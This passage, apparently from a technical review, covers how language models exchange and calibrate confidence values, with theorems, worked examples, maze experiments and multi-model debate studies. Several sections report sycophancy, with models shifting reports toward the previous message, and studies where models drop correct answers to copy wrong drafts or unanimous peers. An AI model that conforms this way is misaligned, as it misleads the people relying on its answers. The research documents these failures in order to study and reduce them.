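for every pair of values $v$ and $v'$ that occurs. If one party sends 0.6 and the other replies with 0.8, the event should happen on 80% of such questions. This is cross-calibration applied to the previous message only.

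A Bayesian's posterior would be accurate given the whole exchange so far, which is far more demanding. If each message can take ten values, there are 100,000 possible exchanges of five messages, but only 100 possible pairs of consecutive messages in each round. Collina and colleagues also prove that, over a long series of questions, a Bayesian with a correct prior becomes conversation calibrated, apart from small chance errors, no matter how the other party behaves.

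If both parties are conversation calibrated, their predictions come within $\varepsilon$ of each other after at most about $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ messages on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the questions. This matches Aaronson's bound. Their final predictions also have a lower mean squared error than either party's first predictions.

Suppose, for example, that on 100 questions one party sent 0.6 and the other replied with 0.8. The second party is conversation calibrated, so the event happened on 80 of them. Predicting 0.6 for all 100 gives a mean squared error of 0.20, and predicting 0.8 gives 0.16. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the gap between the messages. Every disagreement of at least $\varepsilon$ therefore lowers the error on those questions by at least $\varepsilon^2$ on average. While at least a fraction $\delta$ of the exchanges are still going, the overall error falls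 by at least $\varepsilon^2\delta$ in each round. Since the error stays between 0 and 1, there can be at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ such rounds.

In the worst case, the parties might need 1,000 messages per question to come within 0.1 of each other on 90% of questions. Real exchanges may settle much sooner, but the theorem guarantees little about agreement after four messages.

Collina and colleagues also give a method for making any model conversation-calibrated. The model's first message is its prediction. For later rounds, a program divides the other party's messages into narrow ranges and keeps a separate calibrator for each combination of round and range. Each calibrator chooses messages that stay close to the observed frequencies, and it updates when the outcome arrives. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$, which is a billion for $\varepsilon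 = \delta = 0.1$, before any constant factors. The calibrators work only from past outcomes, so the model's evidence on the current question enters the exchange only through its first message.

The result extends to more than two parties. One party can act as a hub, and conversation calibration need only hold between the hub and each of the others, in both directions. The number of messages then grows in proportion to the number of parties.

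In another version, the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. They agree when each expects the other's action to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, which takes about $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ messages. Each party still needs probabilities internally, which must be right on average for every pair of consecutive recommendations.

### Agreement on an inaccurate answer

Agreement is easy to reach if accuracy doesn't matter. Aaronson points out that two agents who ignored their evidence and both estimated 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages.

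Even perfect reasoners can agree on a probability that doesn't reflect everything they know between them. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. Neither bit alone helps predict the event, so they both report 1/2 and stop. Both are conversation calibrated, but if they had shown each other their bits, they would have known whether the event would happen.

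*Collaborative Prediction* therefore adds two requirements. The first is that whenever the combined evidence allows a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one party's own evidence must also allow a slight improvement on that guess. The two random bits don't meet this requirement. The second is a stricter form of conversation calibration. Among questions with the same pair of consecutive messages, no model from a chosen class that uses only the speaker's evidence may predict better than the speaker did. If both requirements hold, the final predictions are at least as accurate as the best model in a chosen class that uses both parties' evidence, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of questions grows.

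Two Bayesians are guaranteed, whatever the prior is, to be at least about as accurate once they agree as the best linear function of their combined evidence. In the example with two bits, that function is the constant 1/2, so the guarantee is only that they do about as well as always answering 1/2.

### Probabilities and actions in a three-bit task

Shi and colleagues compared probability messages with action messages in a task they call chained parity. Alice and Bob have to choose between action 0 and action 1. The evidence consists of several bits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice observes the first, third and later odd-numbered bits, and Bob observes the even-numbered ones. With three bits and weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the probability that action 1 is correct is

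$$p^* = 0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

Both agents know this formula. Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Then $p^* = 0.5 + 0.20 - 0.15 - 0.10 = 0.45$, so action 0 is the better choice, although it is correct only 55% of the time.

Alice speaks first. She doesn't know Bob's bit, so for her the last two terms are as likely to be positive as negative and average out to zero. She sends 0.70. Bob can tell that her first bit is +1, because she would otherwise have sent 0.30. His own bit makes the second term negative, and the third term still averages out to zero for him, so he replies with 0.55. Alice can now tell that his bit is −1, because he would have sent 0.85 if it were +1. She now knows all three bits, so she sends 0.45, and the pair chooses action 0.

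If they send only actions, Alice sends action 1 first. Bob again arrives at 0.55, which favours action 1, so he sends action 1 too. He would have done the same if his bit had been +1, so Alice learns nothing from his message. Her estimate stays at 0.70, and the pair chooses action 1.

| Round | Speaker | Probability message | Action message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | 1 |
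| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | 1 |

Shi and colleagues prove that exact probabilities add one new bit per round in this task, and that the last message always equals $p^*$. The proof requires weights that give different probabilities for different bits. After each round, the squared error exceeds the error under full information by the sum of the squares of the unused weights. Here that excess is 0.0325 after the first message, 0.01 after the second and 0 after the third. If the first weight is larger than the second, action messages never reveal more than the first bit, however long the exchange lasts.

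With these weights, the pair that sends actions picks the worse action in a quarter of all cases. This lowers accuracy only slightly, because the two actions are almost equally good in those cases. Averaged over all combinations of bits, the pair is right 70% of the time when it sends actions and 72.5% when it sends probabilities. The action messages agree from the first round onwards, so their agreement is not a sign that the agents have combined their evidence.

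In a longer version with 30 bits, Shi and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, to play Alice and Bob for five rounds. The error of the probability messages fell as the theory predicts, but the action messages stopped improving.

The task suits probabilities by design. Each message encodes the bits the speaker has worked out, and the receiver knows the formula for decoding it. Alice and Bob could do just as well by sending each other the bits themselves. The comparison with actions is more relevant where agents can't share the evidence itself, for instance because it is too long or the other agent can't interpret it.

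### Distorted probabilities

Shi and colleagues next consider a speaker whose reports are biased. If $p_k$ is the probability the speaker should send and $p_{k-1}$ is the previous message, the speaker actually sends

$$\hat p_k = 0.5 + c\,(p_k - 0.5) + \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - 0.5).$$

A value of $c$ below 1 pulls reports towards 0.5, and a value above 1 exaggerates them. A positive $\lambda$ makes the speaker lean in the same direction as the previous message. This represents sycophancy, a tendency of language models to go along with what they have just read.

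Suppose the first two bits are both +1. After receiving 0.70, Bob should reply with 0.85, but if $c = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0$, he sends $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.35 = 0.605$. Alice knows that an accurate reply would be either 0.85 or 0.55. If she picks the closer value, 0.55, she concludes that Bob's bit is −1. If her own third bit is +1, she then calculates 0.45 and chooses action 0, although action 1 is correct 95% of the time. With action messages, the pair would have chosen action 1.

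With this distortion, Alice concludes that Bob's bit is −1 whatever it really is. Over all combinations of bits, the pair is right only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Alice would do better to ignore Bob's message, and the pair could reach 70% by sending actions instead.

Milder shrinking does no harm in this task, because Alice still picks the right value at any $c$ above about 0.57. A sycophantic speaker can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the bits are +1 and −1, so that Bob should send 0.55, and $c$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.9. He sends 0.725, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.55, so Alice wrongly concludes that his bit is +1.

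#### Why a known distortion loses nothing

If Alice knows that Bob shrinks his reports by a factor of 0.3, she can recover his original probability exactly, because $0.5 + 0.105/0.3 = 0.85$. In the sycophantic case, she first subtracts the part that comes from the previous message, $0.9 \times 0.20 = 0.18$, from Bob's 0.225. She then divides the remaining 0.045 by 0.9 to get 0.05, and adds this to 0.5 to recover 0.55.

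She doesn't need to know $c$ and $\lambda$ if she has a record of past exchanges. In the exchanges where Bob replied to 0.70 with a distorted 0.605, action 1 was correct 85% of the time, so she can treat this reply as 0.85. Shi and colleagues prove that this works for any positive $c$ and any $\lambda$ that keep the reports between 0 and 1. The frequency of correct outcomes, given both the report and the previous message, equals the probability the speaker should have sent. The corrected messages are also conversation calibrated.

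The distortion can also follow any invertible formula, meaning one where, after any given previous message, different probabilities always lead to different reports. A model that writes 0.9 both when it should write 0.85 and when it should write 0.55 breaks this condition, and no correction can distinguish the two cases. The theorem also assumes that the previous message was accurate and that the record of past exchanges is unlimited.

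### Correcting messages round by round

Shi and colleagues turn this result into a procedure for fitting corrections. The procedure needs training examples for which the correct action is known.

1. Run the first speaker on every example and record its raw probabilities.
2. Fit a calibration map to them, using a proper scoring rule.
3. Pass the corrected message for each example to the second speaker and record its raw reply.
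4. Fit another map that takes two inputs, the raw reply and the corrected message before it.
5. Continue in this way with one map per round, so that every speaker responds to corrected messages.

An ordinary calibration map, which uses only the sender's own value, is enough if the sender's only fault is a wrong scale, as in the example with $c = 0.3$. It may not be enough if the sender also shifts its value towards the one it has just read, because the right correction can then depend on the previous message. Maps fitted in this way apply to a particular round and were fitted with a particular partner, so a developer who replaced either model would probably have to refit them.

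### Experiments with mazes

Shi and colleagues tested these ideas on a less artificial problem, a maze task that Davidson and colleagues had designed for pairs of language models. Each maze is a 6-by-6 grid with a start in the top left corner, a goal in the bottom right corner and a single correct path. About 30% of the cells are walls. Each agent gets a map with half the cells hidden, and together the two maps show the whole maze. The agents exchange four messages about each move, then make the move favoured in the last message.

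A single wrong move ends the attempt, so small error rates compound. Even on the shortest possible path, which has 10 moves, a pair that gets each move right 90% of the time, independently of the other moves, would finish only 35% of attempts.

#### Small transformers trained on mazes

Shi and colleagues first trained small transformers to predict the next move from half a map and the other agent's last message. The share of mazes solved rose steadily over the four rounds when the transformers sent probabilities, but not when they sent only their preferred move.

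Two transformers each had half the map of a maze in which the correct move was down. The first gave a probability of 49% to moving right and 39% to moving down. The second gave 89% to moving down, and the first then raised its own probability for down to 99%. If they had exchanged actions instead of probabilities, the first message would have been "right", with no sign that the probabilities for right and down were close.

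The researchers then distorted the probabilities with the formula above, and success fell sharply. When they distorted only the scale, a map based on the sender's own probabilities recovered much of the loss, though the remaining errors built up from round to round. When they added sycophancy as well, maps that also used the previous message recovered nearly all of the loss.

#### Four language models

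The main test used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, none of which had special training on mazes. Shi and colleagues fitted the calibration maps, which were small neural networks, on 100 mazes, then tested each model on 30 other mazes with 10 runs per maze. The results are for each model separately, so they do not cover messages between different models.

Writing out raw probabilities worked slightly better than actions for GPT-4.1-mini, but about as well or worse for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. After correction, all four models solved at least twice as many mazes with four rounds of messages as they had with raw probabilities.

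This is less impressive than it sounds, because success stayed low, far below what the small trained transformers achieved. Doubling a low success rate can also take only a modest improvement per move. A pair that gets each of 10 moves right 80% of the time solves about 11% of mazes, and at 86% it solves about 22%. Shi and colleagues give three likely reasons for the low success: the models had no training on such mazes, the corrections can't add information that the messages lack, and the models may be poor at using the probabilities they receive.

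For GPT-5.4-nano, the corrections may have conveyed little more than the direction of the goal. The path runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A naive correction based only on this fact replaced a model's message with 50% for down and 50% for right whenever the model favoured moving up or left. It did about as well as the fitted maps with GPT-5.4-nano, but with GPT-5 the fitted maps did slightly better after several rounds. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a language model used finer differences in probability.

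Success and measured conversation calibration both improved for all four models, which Shi and colleagues take as support for their explanation. The measure groups moves by the current and previous messages, each made up of four probabilities sorted into ten bins. A run has only a few hundred moves, so many groups may contain just one or two. In groups that small, the measure also improves when predictions merely become more accurate, so its improvement isn't clear evidence that better calibration caused the gains in success.

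#### Repeated sampling and full responses

Shi and colleagues also tried sampling ten answers and sending the share that named each move as its probability. With GPT-4.1-mini, this worked better than sending raw verbalised probabilities and almost as well as sending corrected ones. With GPT-5.4-nano, it worked no better than sending raw verbalised probabilities, and the shares were highly overconfident except when all ten answers agreed. For both models, correcting a single written reply therefore worked at least about as well as sampling and took roughly a tenth of the computation at run time.

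In another test with the same two models, each agent received the other's full response, including any reasoning it contained. Success was close to zero in every round, well below the results with corrected probabilities alone. GPT-5.4-nano could evidently read a maze, since it solved more than 85% of them when working alone with the whole map.

Corrected probabilities worked better than text for these two models on this task, but this doesn't show that text is a worse medium. A map of the maze takes only 36 characters, so an agent could have given its partner all the missing information by copying its half into the message. Either the models did not send the useful information they had, or their partners failed to use it. A pair of models that reliably shared their maps would not need the corrected probabilities.

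## What receiving models do with a stated confidence

A calibrated confidence value helps a receiver only if the receiver responds to it properly. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the receiver is 75% sure of answer B. A calibrated sender then reports answer A with a confidence of 0.7. If the sender's mistakes are independent of the receiver's, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of B to

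$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56,$$

so the receiver should keep its answer. If the sender reports 0.9 instead, the probability of B falls to 0.25 and the receiver should switch.

A receiver that ignores the number might keep B in both cases, while one that defers to any confident sender would switch to A in both. A third might use the number but update too much, and so switch at 0.7 when it should not. Calibrating the sender better would not fix any of these failures.

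### Ignoring the sender's confidence

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them six invented replies attributed to other participants and let them answer again. When all six replies expressed uncertainty, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 44.0% of the time. When all six gave an answer, three of them correctly, it changed its answer 39.4% of the time. Whether the replies were unsure or committed evidently had little effect on this model, but it had a strong effect on Qwen2.5 7B, which changed its answer 7.4% of the time after unsure replies and 31.4% after committed ones.

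These replies expressed uncertainty in words. A tester can find out whether a receiver ignores a numerical confidence by replacing the number with a random one and checking whether the receiver's answers change. Fan and colleagues ran this test on the system described below.

### Deferring to a wrong answer

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a wrong message makes a receiver abandon a right answer. The sender drafted an answer, and the receiver had its own evidence, such as documents or a database layout. The researchers kept this evidence fixed and either showed or hid the draft. The main sender was GPT-4o-mini, and the receivers were GPT-4o-mini and four models from other developers.

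Among 2,667 cases in which a receiver could answer correctly from its own evidence, it answered wrongly in 297 (11.1%) after seeing the draft. The rate reached 32% for the worst combination of receiver and task. In 77 of the 82 switches the researchers checked, the receiver had copied the draft's wrong answer. Labelling the draft as unverified output from a tool made no measurable difference, and telling the receiver to prioritize its evidence did not reduce the switching.

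A receiver can't solve this by discarding every doubtful draft, because drafts also correct many mistakes. On database queries, removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, but removing right drafts lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points, depending on the task. Gong and colleagues calculate that discarding drafts raises accuracy overall only if about 66% of the discarded drafts are wrong on database queries, or 94% on one set of questions about Wikipedia articles. If the receiver chose which drafts to discard by calibrated confidence, the discarded drafts would need an average confidence below 0.34 on the database queries and below 0.06 on the Wikipedia questions. A draft with a confidence of 0.4 would therefore probably be worth keeping on both tasks, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right.

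Gong and colleagues varied the content of the drafts, not a stated confidence, so their results don't show how much a number would reduce deference. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) come closer to testing the effect of confidence. They found that models switched answers most often when they had little confidence in their own answer and high "perceived confidence" in a peer's. However, perceived confidence was the probability the receiver itself gave to the peer's answer, so it measured how plausible the receiver found that answer, not how sure the peer claimed to be. Receivers switched 48% of the time when the peer gave their second choice, compared with 29% when it gave the option they found least plausible. On factual questions, switching to the second choice lowered accuracy.

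Several senders that agree can have a much larger effect than one. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models abandoned a right answer 15.6% of the time when the six replies disagreed, and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous right replies had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%, although the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. Receivers also differed greatly, and with six wrong replies, Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18.4% of its right answers while Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 95.5%.

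A receiver that gives in to pressure can pass on the error with high confidence. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined cases in which models dropped a right answer under pressure. Before the pressure, they gave the right answer an average probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.06. Afterwards, they gave the wrong one 0.92. If such a model reported that probability, the next model in the chain would receive a wrong answer at 0.92 with no sign that the sender had changed its answer. Verbalised confidence might give some warning. In the study by Qu and colleagues, models that changed their answer reported slightly less confidence when the replies were unanimous than when they were mixed.

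### Updating by the wrong amount

To measure whether a receiver updates by the right amount, a researcher needs to tell it how reliable the sender is and then compare its response with Bayes' rule. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions about cities. A model chose between two latitudes for a city and was then told another model's answer and accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the other model, so they could combine any answer with any accuracy. They measured the receiver's confidence from its token probabilities, corrected by temperature scaling.

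Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule required when the advice opposed its answer, and about 1.1 times as much when the advice agreed. In the example at the start of this section, a confidence of 0.7 in the opposite answer should lower the receiver's confidence from 0.75 to 0.56. A change 2.6 times as large would lower it to 0.26, and the receiver would wrongly switch to the opposite answer.

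Showing the model its own earlier answer had the opposite effect. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the earlier one and 32.5% of the time when it could not. Whether a receiver changes its answer too rarely or too readily may therefore depend on how a developer lays out the conversation. The estimates are inexact because the comparison with Bayes' rule starts from the receiver's own confidence, which still had an ECE of 0.09 after temperature scaling.

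### Confidence values in debates between different models

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, added confidence values to debates between models from different developers. Their system, ConfMAD, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. The two models first answered a question independently. Then, for two rounds, they took turns reading each other's answer and reasoning and replying, and could revise their own answers. They were prompted to pay attention to the confidence values and to examine low-confidence answers more closely.

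Lin and Hooi used either the model's verbalised confidence or the geometric mean of the token probabilities in its answer. They sent this value raw or after adjusting it with a calibration map fitted on separate questions from the same benchmark. They tested long arithmetic problems (BIGGSM), mixed reasoning tasks (Big-Bench Hard), exam questions (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table gives the accuracy of the final answers, averaged over the two pairs of models and four benchmarks.

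| Confidence sent | From token probabilities | Verbalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Raw | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Corrected with bins | 75.1% | 74.1% |
| Corrected with temperature scaling | 75.7% | – |
| Corrected with Platt scaling | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Sending raw values raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.4 points, and Platt scaling added another 1.2 to 1.6. Calibration helped most for token probabilities on BIGGSM with Phi-4, where Platt scaling raised accuracy from 69.4% to 74.7%. On MATH, Platt scaling never improved accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Correcting verbalised values with bins gave lower average accuracy than sending them raw.

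Calibration helped most clearly where the wrong model tended to have the higher raw value. In debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, Lin and Hooi counted the cases in which only one model was right and the two reported different values. After the first exchange, the right model had the higher raw token score in only 27 of 99 cases. With Platt scaling, it had the higher value in 100 of 174. Final accuracy was 80.1% with raw scores, 83.5% with scaled scores, and 80.5% without confidence values.

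Some of these gains come from how the program settled disagreements, not from receivers using the numbers. If the models still disagreed at the end, the program picked the more confident one's answer, or a random one if there were no confidence values. Confidence values could therefore improve the result even if neither model used them. However, each model's own final answers also became more accurate. On MMLU, Llama scored 82.0% alone, 76.7% after debating GPT-4o-mini without confidence values, and 83.4% after debating it with Platt-scaled token scores. Llama seems to have benefited mainly by giving up fewer right answers. Some of this improvement could also come from the instruction to examine weak answers closely. A test with random confidence values could separate the effect of the instruction from that of the values.

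### Training debaters to report and use confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) that adding calibrated confidence values to a debate does not ensure that the debating models weigh them sensibly. The researchers trained models both to report calibrated confidence and to use the values they receive.

One theoretical result is that debate has no tendency to improve answers if every debater gives equal weight to every answer. In a simple version, a debater's belief is a set of counts, such as 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, which gives the right answer a belief of 0.6. The debater then hears from five others, who are each right with probability 0.6. On average, it adds 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief stays at 6/10. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.5, and the debater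 weights each answer by its confidence, it adds 2.4 and 1.0 instead, and its belief rises to 5.4/8.4, or about 0.64.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, weighting by confidence raises the debaters' average belief in the right answer. This condition requires only discrimination, so the values do not need to be calibrated. The proof also assumes that all the debaters are alike.

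For the experiments, Zhu and colleagues ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5 7B or five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each debater gave an answer with a confidence from 0 to 10. One part of the training reward depended on the confidence value $c$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and on whether the answer was right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$):

$$y \ln c + (1-y)\ln(1-c).$$

This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. The other part rewarded a debater for giving the right answer after reading the others' answers and confidence values, so the debater had a reason to follow confident peers only when doing so led to right answers.

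The researchers also tried starting debates with a more varied set of answers, chosen from ten samples, so that the right answer was more likely to be among them. The table shows accuracy averaged over six question sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with varied starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
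| Varied answers, trained to pick the right one | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied answers, trained with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Starting with varied answers improved ordinary debate by 4.6 points for Qwen and 2.8 for Llama, without any training. Confidence training without varied answers improved it by 5.2 and 4.2 points. Combining the two helped Qwen only slightly more than confidence training alone and did not help Llama.

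The fairest test of the confidence reward compares the two trained methods that use varied answers. Removing this reward, so that training rewarded only right answers, lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The comparison doesn't show how much of that difference came from learning to report confidence and how much from learning to use it. Pairing a debater trained to report calibrated values with an untrained receiver could separate the two.

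### MASCAL

Fan and colleagues train the sender and the receiver separately, in a method they call MASCAL. They use it for pipelines in which a downstream model completes, combines or reviews the work of upstream models. It works as follows:

1. The upstream model writes its answer and then a short analysis of what could be wrong with it. Software reads the confidence from the model's raw scores for two special tokens, one meaning high confidence and one meaning low:
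$$c = \sigma(z_{\text{high}} - z_{\text{low}}).$$
If the high-confidence score is larger by 1.4, the confidence value is 0.80.

2. Training rewards right answers, and it also rewards analyses that lead to accurate confidence values, using the formula $1-(y-c)^2$. A separate calibration loss adjusts the two token scores directly:
$$L = -\bigl[y\ln c + (1-y)\ln(1-c)\bigr].$$
A wrong answer costs 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.92 at 0.6.

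3. The researchers freeze the upstream model, so that further training cannot change it. It then writes reports, with confidence values, on a second half of the training questions.

4. The downstream model trains on these reports with the same rewards and calibration loss. During training, it therefore sees the kinds of mistakes the upstream model really makes and the confidence values it attaches to them.

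5. Training gives extra weight to the downstream model's tokens that respond to the upstream confidence. To find them, software hides the upstream value and calculates how much the log-probability of each token changes. If this change is $\Delta_t$, the token's weight is
$$w_t = 1 + 0.5\,(\tanh|\Delta_t| - \bar s),$$
where $\bar s$ is the average of $\tanh|\Delta_t|$ over the whole reply.

Suppose the upstream value doubles the probability that the downstream model starts a new search. Then $|\Delta_t| = \ln 2$ and $\tanh|\Delta_t| = 0.6$. If $\tanh|\Delta_t|$ averages 0.1 over the reply, the token that starts the search gets a weight of 1.25, while a token that the value does not affect gets 0.95. Training then reinforces the decision to search more strongly than other tokens if the final answer is better than the model's other attempts at the question, and discourages it more strongly if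 the answer is worse.

### MASCAL with hidden and random values

Fan and colleagues tested three arrangements. In a handoff, one upstream model answers part of a question, and the downstream model searches for the rest. In fusion, the downstream model receives two upstream reports on the same part. In review, the downstream model checks a complete answer to a logic or mathematics problem. The table shows average accuracy. "Trained" models in the first two rows received rewards for right answers but not for calibration.

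| System | Handoff | Fusion | Logic review | Maths review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained single model | 50.5% | 50.5% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Trained models, no confidence sent | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| MASCAL | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| MASCAL, confidence hidden | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| MASCAL, random confidence | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

MASCAL, which hands work to a second model along with a confidence value, beat a single trained model by 8.5 points. Hiding the confidence value from the second model lowered MASCAL's score by 9.0 points, to slightly below the single model's. This shows that the second model used the value, and it made more searches when the value was low.

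In the review tasks, the confidence value contributed much less. On mathematics, MASCAL was 5.8 points more accurate than the trained models that sent no confidence, and 4.5 of those points remained when the researchers hid the value. Most of that improvement therefore probably came from the additional training rather than the confidence value. When a solution shows its working, the reviewer can also check it without relying on a number.

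The results with random values show that training a receiver to use confidence can make it vulnerable to bad values. In the mathematics review, performance fell 1.3 points when the value was hidden, but 5.6 points when it was replaced with a random one. The reviewer could judge solutions fairly well without a confidence value, but a meaningless one misled it. MASCAL's training had used only reports from the calibrated upstream model, so it gave the reviewer no reason to learn to discount unreliable values.

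Fan and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the extra token weighting, accuracy fell by 3.6 points in the handoff and 4.2 in fusion, but by only 0.4 in the mathematics review. Using a written confidence value instead of the two token scores lowered handoff accuracy from 59.0% to 50.0%. For messages between companies, the sender's provider would have to compute a confidence value from the token scores and include it in the message.

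Removing the calibration loss lowered accuracy on the fusion task to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of models that sent no confidence. Fan and colleagues conclude that an uncalibrated signal can be worse than none. But they describe this test as a change to the downstream model's training, which would leave the upstream values calibrated. If so, the result shows that the loss helps the downstream model learn, not that uncalibrated messages mislead it. On the other three tasks, the version without the loss was still more accurate than the models that sent no confidence.

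The downstream model could also work in longer chains without further training. MASCAL reached 37.9% on three-step questions, compared with 32.4% for trained models that sent no confidence, and 20.2% on four-step questions, compared with 17.2%.

### Copies of one model and different models

Of these three systems, only ConfMAD sent confidence values between different models. Zhu and colleagues used copies of one model in each debate. Fan and colleagues trained the upstream and downstream models separately, but started both from Qwen3-8B. They left combinations of different model families to future work. The maze experiments also tested each model only with a copy of itself.

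Copies of one model use roughly the same confidence scale, so a receiver can often rely on the order of their values even if they are miscalibrated. That order may be unreliable across different models. Suppose model A is right on 40 of 100 answers, with an average confidence of 0.9 on its right answers and 0.8 on its wrong ones. Model B is right on 80 of 100, with averages of 0.6 and 0.5. Each model is more confident on average when it is right, but over all 200 answers, the average confidence is 0.70 for right answers and about 0.73 for wrong ones. Weighting these answers by raw confidence could move a debate towards the wrong ones.

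Calibrating A and B separately would correct the order of the pooled answers, because answers with higher values would then be right more often. This is a better argument for calibrating values passed between models than the results from copies. ConfMAD partly supports it, because Platt scaling improved average accuracy with both methods of obtaining confidence. However, the same researchers controlled both models and fitted the calibration maps on questions from the benchmark used for testing. Companies that exchange messages may have neither advantage.

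MASCAL's downstream model learned from one frozen upstream model or, for fusion, from two trained in the same way. It could also have learned to use a consistent but miscalibrated scale, just as Alice could recover Bob's original probability from a known distortion. MASCAL's success therefore doesn't show that the receiver needed calibrated values. Calibration would matter more if an operator replaced the sender, because the receiver could keep interpreting 0.8 as it did before. Researchers could test this by connecting a trained downstream model to a calibrated sender from another family, without further training, and comparing the result with that from an uncalibrated sender.

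Even with calibrated senders, a receiver may treat the same message differently depending on the sender's name. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven simulated peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label and 6.9% when a label said they were GPT models. When the label named the receiver's own family, the rate was 16.4%, which was not a statistically significant increase over no label. Labelling the receiver "Group Blue" and the peers "Group Green" lowered the rate further, to 4.2%, so GPT models' perceived reliability cannot fully explain the effect.

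Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The peers also sent no confidence values, so it is unclear whether a label would change how a receiver uses a stated 0.9. If it does, software that applies calibration maps would still need the sender's identity, but the receiving model might use the corrected value better without seeing the sender's name.

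## Combining several models' confidence into one value

A receiver that consults several models often needs a single probability for the answer it chooses. MARGIN adds up the confidence values behind each answer, which is enough to choose one, but a total such as 3.4 is not a probability, so the receiver can't compare it with a probability threshold. Two standard formulas combine several probabilities into one, but they can give very different results from the same calibrated values because each is right for a different amount of overlap in the models' evidence.

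### The linear pool and the log-odds pool

Suppose $n$ models report probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ for the same event, such as a particular answer being right. The linear pool is their weighted average:

$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,p_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

A weighted average of the models' confidence values always lies between the lowest and the highest value. It is correct if one of the models has all the relevant evidence, the receiver doesn't know which one, and each model's weight is the probability that it is the one with that evidence. It is also correct if all the models have the same evidence and therefore report the same calibrated value.

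The log-odds pool adds up evidence. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the event before any model has looked at the question. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right).$$

Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, the quantity that speaker-recognition systems report. The prior is subtracted from each model's report so that it is counted only once. By Bayes' rule, the result is correct if the models are calibrated, start from the same prior, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. The last condition means that if you already knew whether the event happened, one model's evidence would not help you predict another's.

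### Two models that both report 0.8

If two calibrated models each report a probability of 0.8 for an event with a prior of 0.5, each report corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. When their evidence is independent given whether the event occurs, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If both models read the same document and drew the same conclusion from it, the combined probability is still 0.8.

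The table shows what this means for 100 yes-or-no questions. In every row, each model gives its chosen answer a confidence of 0.8 on every question and is right on 80 of them, so each model is calibrated.

| Overlap in evidence | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Share right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Partial overlap | 72 | 16 | 12 | 86% |
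| Independent given the truth | 64 | 32 | 4 | 94% |
| Never wrong together | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

A receiver that sees only the two values of 0.8 can't tell which row applies. Suppose it gains 1 point for accepting a right answer and loses 9 for accepting a wrong one, so its threshold is 0.9. If it uses the log-odds pool, it accepts every answer on which the models agree. It then gains about 0.4 points per answer if the models used independent evidence, but loses 1 point per answer if both models used the same evidence.

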